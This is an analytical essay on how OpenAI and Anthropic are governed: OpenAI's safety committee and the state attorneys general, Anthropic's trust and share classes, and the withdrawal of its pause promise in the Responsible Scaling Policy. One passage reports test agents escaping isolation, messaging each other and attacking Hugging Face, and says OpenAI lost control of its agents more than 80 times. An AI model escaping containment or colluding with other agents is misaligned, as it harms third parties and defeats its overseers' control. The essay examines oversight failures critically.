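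So the outcome removed an obstacle to OpenAI's plans, but the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or how far a charity may go in turning its work into a business. The case also showed a weakness in relying on private parties to enforce a charity's obligations, because OpenAI's structure changed in stages over a decade, and a donor who waits to see where the stages lead may be too late to sue.

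Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. On 19 May Musk asked the court to enter final judgment on the two claims immediately, because a party normally cannot appeal while other parts of a case are pending. As of Mondaq's account, which follows the case into August 2026, the court had not entered that judgment and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Claims about competition and false advertising were continuing, as were OpenAI's counterclaims and court-ordered mediation.

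### The 2025 terms in use

The trial produced the best public evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that nobody had pushed back. This is more than many critics expected, but it is the chair's own account and doesn't show when or why the delays occurred. Some may have occurred before the restructuring, since the committee already existed then.

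A harder test came in summer 2026, when agents running on unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. According to Not For Private Gain's chronology, agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, carrying out more than 17,000 separate actions. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only a week afterwards, when Hugging Face made the attack public.

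There is no public record of what the committee knew or did during those weeks. Its best-known power, halting a release, could not help because the harm came from models that OpenAI had not released. Clause 9 also gives it oversight of model development, which seems to include testing, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines its right of approval. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee lacked the power to intervene, lacked the information, or had both and did nothing. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that ensures safety.

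The committee may also have played a part in private when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that September, but Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* does not mention it.

*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker 2026) reports that Delaware then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after approving the restructuring. On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). He could have brought claims under those laws against a developer that had signed no memorandum, so the suit is better evidence of his willingness to act than of the memorandum's strength.

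The complaint also raises doubts about whether the state can detect a breach. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, yet answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. If this is right, the state lacked a clear view of the company's worst failures even after a year in which it was entitled to regular meetings and "timely information." No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger monitoring and more isolated test environments.

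Dependence on a developer may make a regulator hesitate, but it did not stop Bonta from suing OpenAI, even though California had a great deal to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the AI industry brought $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites budget projections in which this money helps turn a deficit into a surplus.

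OpenAI's record on the memorandum's more formal terms is mixed. It met the deadline for a second director who serves only the nonprofit by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, calls this the bare minimum because the other nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. It also reports that Altman holds more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. The review accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, whereas Not For Private Gain, another critic, lists the mission clause as met, with no public change since. As of September, OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report, which was due around the end of October.

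OpenAI's preparations for a stock-market listing could test the clauses on control. It filed confidentially on 8 June 2026, three weeks after the verdict against Musk. Its last funding round had valued it at $852 billion. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the company had not chosen a date and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out while private. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts* says the 2025 restructuring paved the way for the listing, and quotes an analyst who saw few other sources for the capital OpenAI needs.

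A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project's California arm has asked Bonta to revisit the memorandum before any listing. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. In September the group knew of no event that had triggered the 21 days' notice, but the filing is confidential, so the public cannot check what share structure OpenAI is considering. If the listing requires the nonprofit's written approval, nine of the eleven directors voting on it will also be members of the board requesting it.

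## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock-market listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of five outside trustees who own no stock in the company but hold a special share that lets them elect and remove directors. OpenAI's nonprofit has an equivalent role, but it shares most of its directors with the company it oversees. Anthropic's seven founders knew OpenAI's arrangements well because they had all worked there. Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

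The trust now operates inside a listed company. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement to the US securities regulator on 1 June. It published the statement on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. In the months before the sale, Anthropic also changed the rules on who controls the company.

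### The design of 2023

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it was founded in 2021. Its directors could therefore weigh the public's interest against profit, but only stockholders elected them, an arrangement Bebchuk and Tallarita distrust. In 2023 the company created a class of stock, Class T, and gave it to the trust.

The trust's power to choose Anthropic's directors grew in stages. The trustees could choose one director at first, and were to choose a majority of the board within four years, as the company reached certain dates and fundraising milestones. Anthropic also had to notify the trustees of actions that could significantly alter the company. Trustees served one-year terms and elected their own successors. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, left in 2024 and now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

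Anthropic presented the arrangement as an experiment, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The founders and large investors could therefore have imposed new terms if they had agreed on them. The required majority increased as the trust gained seats, so the trust was easiest to change at the start. The company could also enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough equity for long enough, so the trustees were supposed to check the same people who could discipline them.

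TIME reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. His answer was good news for investors but more ambiguous for anyone relying on the trust, because a board that can never surprise its investors may also be unable to stop a chief executive those investors like.

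### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
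| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of Class T directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The founders' company, Founder LLC, holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which follows the final prospectus, each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to cast the Class F share, though some decisions need more. If no majority forms, the share generally follows the split among Class A holders. Unlike Musk at SpaceX, Amodei therefore can't control the company alone, but any four founders who agree can usually outvote everyone else on an ordinary question.

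Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic but few votes. Each stake was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price of $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Both companies hold Class N shares, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of the filing in the newsletter thezvi. They have more leverage as suppliers than as shareholders, since Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing.

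Mowshowitz also explains that employees' votes through their Class E shares depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. This gives the most say to those who have pledged the most, who should be a little less tempted by a higher share price, though they still work for the founders.

### Who can remove whom

Press accounts disagree about how many of the seven directors the trust elects. The Tech Portal counts four. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story, counts three and treats the seventh seat separately. Both counts are defensible. Four seats belong to Class T, so Anthropic can call them a majority of the board, but the trust has sole control over only three of them. It nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint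 or remove that person.

| Office | Who appoints | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Three Class T directors | The trust | The trust |
| Seventh director, also Class T | The trust, if the nominating committee consents | The trust, if the nominating committee consents |
| Three other directors | Stockholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by the founders | The same stockholders |
| Chief executive | The board | The board |

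If the trustees concluded that Amodei was taking unacceptable risks, they couldn't dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would need the votes of four of the seven directors. The trustees can fill three seats with people who share their view, but the founders' votes decide three others, so the seventh director would have the deciding vote. If that director sided with Amodei, he would keep his job, because the trustees can't replace that director unless the nominating committee agrees.

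The founders' power is also limited. Their 50.1% doesn't count in the election of Class T directors, and they can't choose the seventh director without a nomination from the trust. A director both sides accepted could later turn against management, and the founders' committee could not remove that person by itself. So neither side is guaranteed a majority, but a deadlock favours the founders because they already run the company.

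The nominating committee, which limits the trust's authority, can include Anthropic's president because of an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has most of the power to elect directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is one of the seven founders and Dario Amodei's sister.

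Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can also overrule the trust by voting together with employees. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to defeat their board, but Anthropic's employees can use a formal vote without resigning. To win such a vote, the trust would have to persuade people whose careers depend on the managers it was opposing. But the founders cannot set the trust aside on their own, and employees who cared strongly about safety might refuse to help them.

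Founder control can end under terms described in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. Five of the seven founders would therefore have to leave, and the founders would keep their powers for almost 18 months after the fifth departure.

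When the founders lose their appointment rights, the trust keeps its own, and Class A holders begin electing the other directors. According to KSL, the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. If the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

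The trust should therefore be strongest after most of the founders have left. Mowshowitz expects those departures well after the date by which Anthropic expects the singularity, when AI would transform the world faster than people can follow. If he is right, the trustees will have the least power over management in the years when a breach would be most profitable.

### Would the trustees use their power?

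The trustees lack one obvious financial reason to weaken safety, because they own no shares that would gain value from an early release and Class T shares carry no right to profits. This resembles the fixed wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend when part of a job is hard to measure. But a fixed wage doesn't reward extra effort, so a trustee who spends months investigating a worrying model earns no more than one who reads the board papers and approves of them.

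It is also unclear how much the trustees would know. The company might meet a duty to notify them of major corporate changes without telling them about an alarming test result. The trust helps approve the company's risk reports, but it does not run the company or set its strategy, as Libnanews explains. Its main functions are to appoint directors and give advice. It must get much of its information from managers or from directors who depend on managers. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position in 2023.

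The listing may make it more likely that somebody notices a breach. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that public companies release more information, partly because the law requires it and partly because investors keep asking questions. But investors will ask most about matters that affect the share price. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and few of them asked about governance, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

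The trustees' backgrounds are another concern. Their chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Ben Bernanke formerly led the US central bank. The directors they have chosen include Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People who have run large institutions may be better than researchers at noticing when a chief executive is evading a question, but they are less likely to spot a flaw in a test of a model's capabilities and would need specialist staff or outside advisers for that.

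Even a well-informed trust would have only crude ways to influence the company. Gadinis points out that trustees who disagree with the directors must go to the trouble of removing them, and may not be able to remove a majority. Removing directors would start a public fight with the founders, unsettle customers and possibly lead to a vote that overruled the trust. Keeping quiet would usually do a trustee no harm. Trustees could also advise directors privately, and directors may well listen to people who can replace them.

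There is no public record of the trust opposing Anthropic's management or removing a director over a disagreement about safety. The trustees may have agreed with management, settled disagreements in private, or not tried very hard. OpenAI's safety chair had to describe his committee's interventions under oath, but no trial has produced similar evidence about Anthropic's trust. When Amodei announced the pause in late November, outsiders could not tell whether the trustees had asked for it, approved it or learnt of it afterwards.

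### Protection from investors, and accountability to whom

The argument for Anthropic's structure is that it gives directors freedom they would otherwise lack. Gadinis uses Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, their duty to shareholders left them little choice but to sell, because he had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other interests. At Anthropic, the founders' votes help protect that freedom in practice, because disappointed shareholders can't replace the directors who use it.

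The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the filing's warning to investors that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Underwood also expects the company to choose safety over making money, and thinks this might put some investors off. The pause is early evidence for his view, because Anthropic announced it while the share price was falling, when the managers of an ordinary listed company might have worried about a shareholder revolt. However, the pause was short, and the founders chose it themselves.

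Critics reply that the structure frees the founders from investors without making them answer to the public. In a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, Glenn Davis, who directs the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, said that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said in the same article that the changes before the listing had "watered down" the trust's authority, though he did not think they had fundamentally altered how Anthropic is governed.

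The council speaks for investors, who would like more power, and giving it to them could easily make Anthropic less cautious. Its complaint still identifies the weak point in the defence, which is that protection from shareholders removes one source of pressure to hurry but doesn't create pressure to be careful. The structure lets the founders act on a commitment to safety if they have one, but it protects their decisions just as well if they change their minds or come to believe that the world is safer when Anthropic stays ahead.

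Unlike the trustees, the founders also have money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including certain stock options. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, which would leave each of them about $4 billion from these shares. The pledge weakens their personal motive to want a higher share price but does not remove it, because a higher price would also give them more to donate.

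### Who can sue

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware's corporation law gives almost none of the affected people, or the rest of humanity, a way to enforce that duty. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and the attorney general has no role like the one that let the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervene over OpenAI's charity.

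The law also requires the stockholders who sue to own, together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. The listing therefore greatly lowered this minimum for Anthropic's stockholders. At the offer price, the company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, and 2% of them would have cost about $22 billion. A group now needs roughly 24,000 shares at that price, which a few wealthy employees or a safety charity could afford. The trust's single share has no economic rights and would almost certainly not meet the minimum.

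Winning such a case would be much harder than starting one. Directors meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that discussed a risky release, heard from its safety staff and decided to go ahead would probably pass that test. Unless the company's charter says otherwise, failing to meet this duty does not by itself count as bad faith or disloyalty, which makes it difficult to win damages from directors personally. Delaware also requires the company to report to stockholders on its public benefit only every two years, and lets it choose its own standards for measuring success.

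Stockholders have rarely brought suits of this kind, and most have little reason to, since they would be paying legal fees to reduce their own company's earnings. They might be more willing to sue over lost profits. The board's duty to balance includes stockholders' financial interests, so an investor who lost money during Amodei's pause could argue that the board had neglected those interests. The court would apply the same lenient test, which protects cautious decisions as readily as reckless ones.

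## Anthropic's promise to pause, and how it was withdrawn

The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps decide who runs Anthropic. In September 2023 the company also promised that, whoever ran it, it would stop training and releasing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and would not resume until the safeguards caught up. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026.

The promise was the core of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

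### How the promise worked

The policy was a set of if-then rules. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. Some safeguards were meant to prevent misuse, and others to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, as Anthropic (2026) later explained, it could not yet tell what safeguards such powerful models would need.

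Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summed up the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of March 2025 allowed the company to release a model only if the model was comfortably below the next threshold, or if Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and assessed the model again.

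The consequence of crossing a threshold was fairly clear, but Anthropic chose the tests, interpreted the results and could edit the rules. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted several lapses in the first year, including finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to design the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders.

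### What the policy changed

The best evidence that the policy affected Anthropic's conduct is the work the company did to meet ASL-3. It built classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

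In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes how this worked inside the company. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to handle complaints about false alarms, decide on exemption requests and make sure that partners selling Claude used the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities. The policy gave them a shared goal that leadership had publicly endorsed, and a Responsible Scaling Officer to settle disputes. Staff could not simply trade the safeguards for an earlier launch, which resembles the restriction that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for work that is hard to measure.

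Karnofsky is unsure whether the filters were worth the effort. He also worries that the policy drew attention to a few prominent security measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, and away from many small repairs. A commenter on his post estimates that anyone can jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly delay a serious weapon-maker. The commenter, who admits to having spent only about five hours on the question, disputes how well the filters work but does not dispute that the policy led Anthropic to build them.

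### The exception for reckless rivals

From the start, the policy let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions in response to a competitor's actions. Williams and Freund trace how this exception grew. In the first version, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and AI could help to prevent it. Under the second version, of October 2024, another developer only had to pass, or be about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which could easily happen in ordinary competition. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the danger.

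METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recommended such exceptions when it proposed these policies in 2023, with Karnofsky's help. But METR wanted any company that used one to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Companies would have been reluctant to admit that, so the requirement would have discouraged misuse of the exception.

OpenAI gave itself a similar exception in the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that another developer had built or released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It also had to judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions were stricter than Anthropic's in one respect,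 since a rival about to cross a threshold did not trigger the exception. But OpenAI itself judged whether the conditions were met, and the required level of protection fell with the rival's. If several companies adopt the same clause, the least careful developer can lower the minimum for all of them.

Anthropic could have kept its old promise until it needed the exception. Karnofsky considered this but feared competitors would learn that a company could abandon its commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, without anyone reacting. He preferred to rewrite the policy openly and in advance.

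### What version 3.0 kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table lists the main items.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
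| Help for expert teams to make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend ASL-3-level protections to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-level theft |
| AI systems with the access and skill to commit serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage |
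| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research | Security research, full logs of critical development work, tests of the models' tendencies, better internal attacks on its own safeguards, and reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the AI itself |

Anthropic gave up its promise to adopt stronger safeguards later and to pause if they were late, but it did not weaken any safeguard already in use. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if competitors were careless. It now starts from a lower standard and raises it if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

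Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for the withdrawn promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. Some are specific enough to check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed, by January 2027, to be at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined, and it reached that goal in October 2026.

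Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must cover Anthropic's released models and the riskier models it uses only internally. They must also explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

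The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a report is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must also approve the decision if it relies heavily on a comparison with the risks other companies' models already pose. Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model (one that has crossed the research-automation threshold) and its public version omits information an independent researcher would need. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

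An appendix retains two promises to delay, both conditional on the state of the competition:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safety.

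If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but need not delay. The appendix also does not require Anthropic to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic feared when it dropped the old promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records four later revisions, made between April and July. In April the company added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. Later that month it gave the trust regular briefings, the right to request an outside review, and a veto over the choice of reviewers. This makes the trustees somewhat less dependent on what managers choose to tell them. In May Anthropic revised the threshold for new biological and chemical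 weapons. In July it reworded the research threshold. It also began requiring that at least 200 employees see a completely unredacted Risk Report, rather than all staff with regular clearance, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material.

### The case for withdrawing it

Anthropic's first argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

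The higher safety levels made this problem worse, because a single company might be unable to reach them. The research institute RAND says its highest security level, meant to keep out the most capable national hacking agencies, is not currently possible and will probably require help from the national security community. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed attackers in time without stopping development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much. He also thought the public would see a company that paused alone as alarmist, because the evidence of danger was still ambiguous. For example, Anthropic could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.

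Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but add that a company which believes only regulation can solve it should campaign for regulation harder than Anthropic has. Every frontier developer can also make the same argument by pointing to a rival that would carry on, and if all of them reason this way, none will pause. The argument is also much stronger against a pause of several years than against one of several weeks.

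The second argument is about honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop work. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

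The hostage formula, pH ≥ G, explains the pressure. G is the cost a company avoids by keeping quiet instead of pausing. The chance of discovery, p, is low when tests are ambiguous, because a doubtful judgment is hard to tell apart from a dishonest one. A harsher self-imposed penalty for crossing a threshold raises G, which makes concealment more tempting.

Anthropic solved this by reducing the penalty, but it could also have let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. An outside evaluator with full access to the company's data would not have to pause its own work, so it would not share the company's incentive to avoid that finding. Karnofsky replies that few organisations have both the expertise and the independence, and that it would be difficult to publicly rebut a reviewer who judged unreasonably from secret material. These are good reasons to introduce outside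 review gradually, but weaker reasons to drop the pause before the reviewers are ready.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky argues that the policy's text always allowed revision and that a voluntary pause was never a central aim. He had wanted ambitious goals that would make the company work harder on safety, and found that impossible ones had the opposite effect. Staff preparing for ASL-4 could either attempt something that would probably fail or make small improvements and hope the threshold was far away. He compares the new goals to a runner trying for a personal best, which produces a faster time than trying for the world record.

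Karnofsky's critics object less to the policy's text than to what Anthropic's employees said about it. The commenter on his post recalls employees describing the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions, and says they dismissed and sometimes insulted people who predicted that the company would change it. On this view, Anthropic broke a promise even though it had reserved the right to amend the policy. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. This matters because anyone whom the policy persuaded to join Anthropic, or to trust it more, relied on that impression rather than on a footnote about rivals.

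The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the withdrawal among the ways Anthropic had acted against its stated concerns. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including delaying the company's Mythos model and strictly filtering biological questions. These decisions suggest that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up money for safety, but they are weak evidence of whether the company will keep a particular promise.

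Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they never expected the company to pause. But they worry that the change makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They also suggest firmer commitments that Anthropic could realistically have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a promise to pause for a limited time, say two months. That promise would have been much easier to keep than one with no end date.

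### A promise with no outside enforcer

People on both sides describe the old policy as Anthropic tying itself to the mast. Ulysses had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and ordered them to ignore him if he asked to be untied. The crew mattered more than the rope, and Anthropic had no equivalent of the crew. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. By contrast, OpenAI's nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission.

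Anthropic also backed the promise with nothing but its reputation. It could have deposited money that it would forfeit if it abandoned the promise, or given the trust a veto over any weakening of the policy.

The history fits the theory of time inconsistency well. Much of the benefit came early. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes an essay in which Amodei says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. The largest burden was still to come, but by 2026 it was getting close. The leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had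 dealt with the risk of misalignment. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

Karnofsky gives a different but compatible account. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before those test results, and says the main reason was what the company had learnt about design flaws. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, because this revision took so long and so much effort. There was real resistance, but it came from people who worked for the company or sat on its board. A company will want to drop a promise as the time to keep it approaches, whether it has learnt that the promise was unwise or merely finds it burdensome. An outsider with a say over the change could have asked for evidence of which reason applied.

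### Looking for the reputational cost

Neither customers nor investors visibly punished Anthropic. The National Law Review reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, when version 3.0 appeared, against $1.2 billion a year earlier. Revenue might have grown faster under the old policy, but any loss was too small to stand out. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that by the fourth day of Anthropic's presentations before its listing, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were for sale. Customers and investors also had the least reason to object, because a pause would have delayed the products that customers wanted and the profits that investors expected.

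The withdrawal is more likely to harm Anthropic through its staff. Anthropic warned in its filing that employees who had joined for its safety mission might lose trust in management if they thought the company was falling short. The warning does not show that anyone left over version 3.0. Williams and Freund note that some outsiders did lose confidence, and the commenter on Karnofsky's post now finds it hard to have a non-adversarial relationship with the company. Their distrust did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing this promise, though it may make the company's next promise less useful to it.

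### The threshold declared in November 2026

The new policy faced its first serious test in November. By then, Anthropic would reach the research-automation threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly be responsible for much of a doubling in the pace of progress, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so models that normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure would have to improve 81-fold.

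The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than double. Anthropic had given METR access to private data, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the company's private figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

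On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. One would expect such candour from Karnofsky's second argument, since meeting the threshold no longer risked stopping the company's work. But Anthropic had other reasons to disclose this. It was selling shares to the public, which makes misleading statements legally risky, and METR had published its findings five days earlier.

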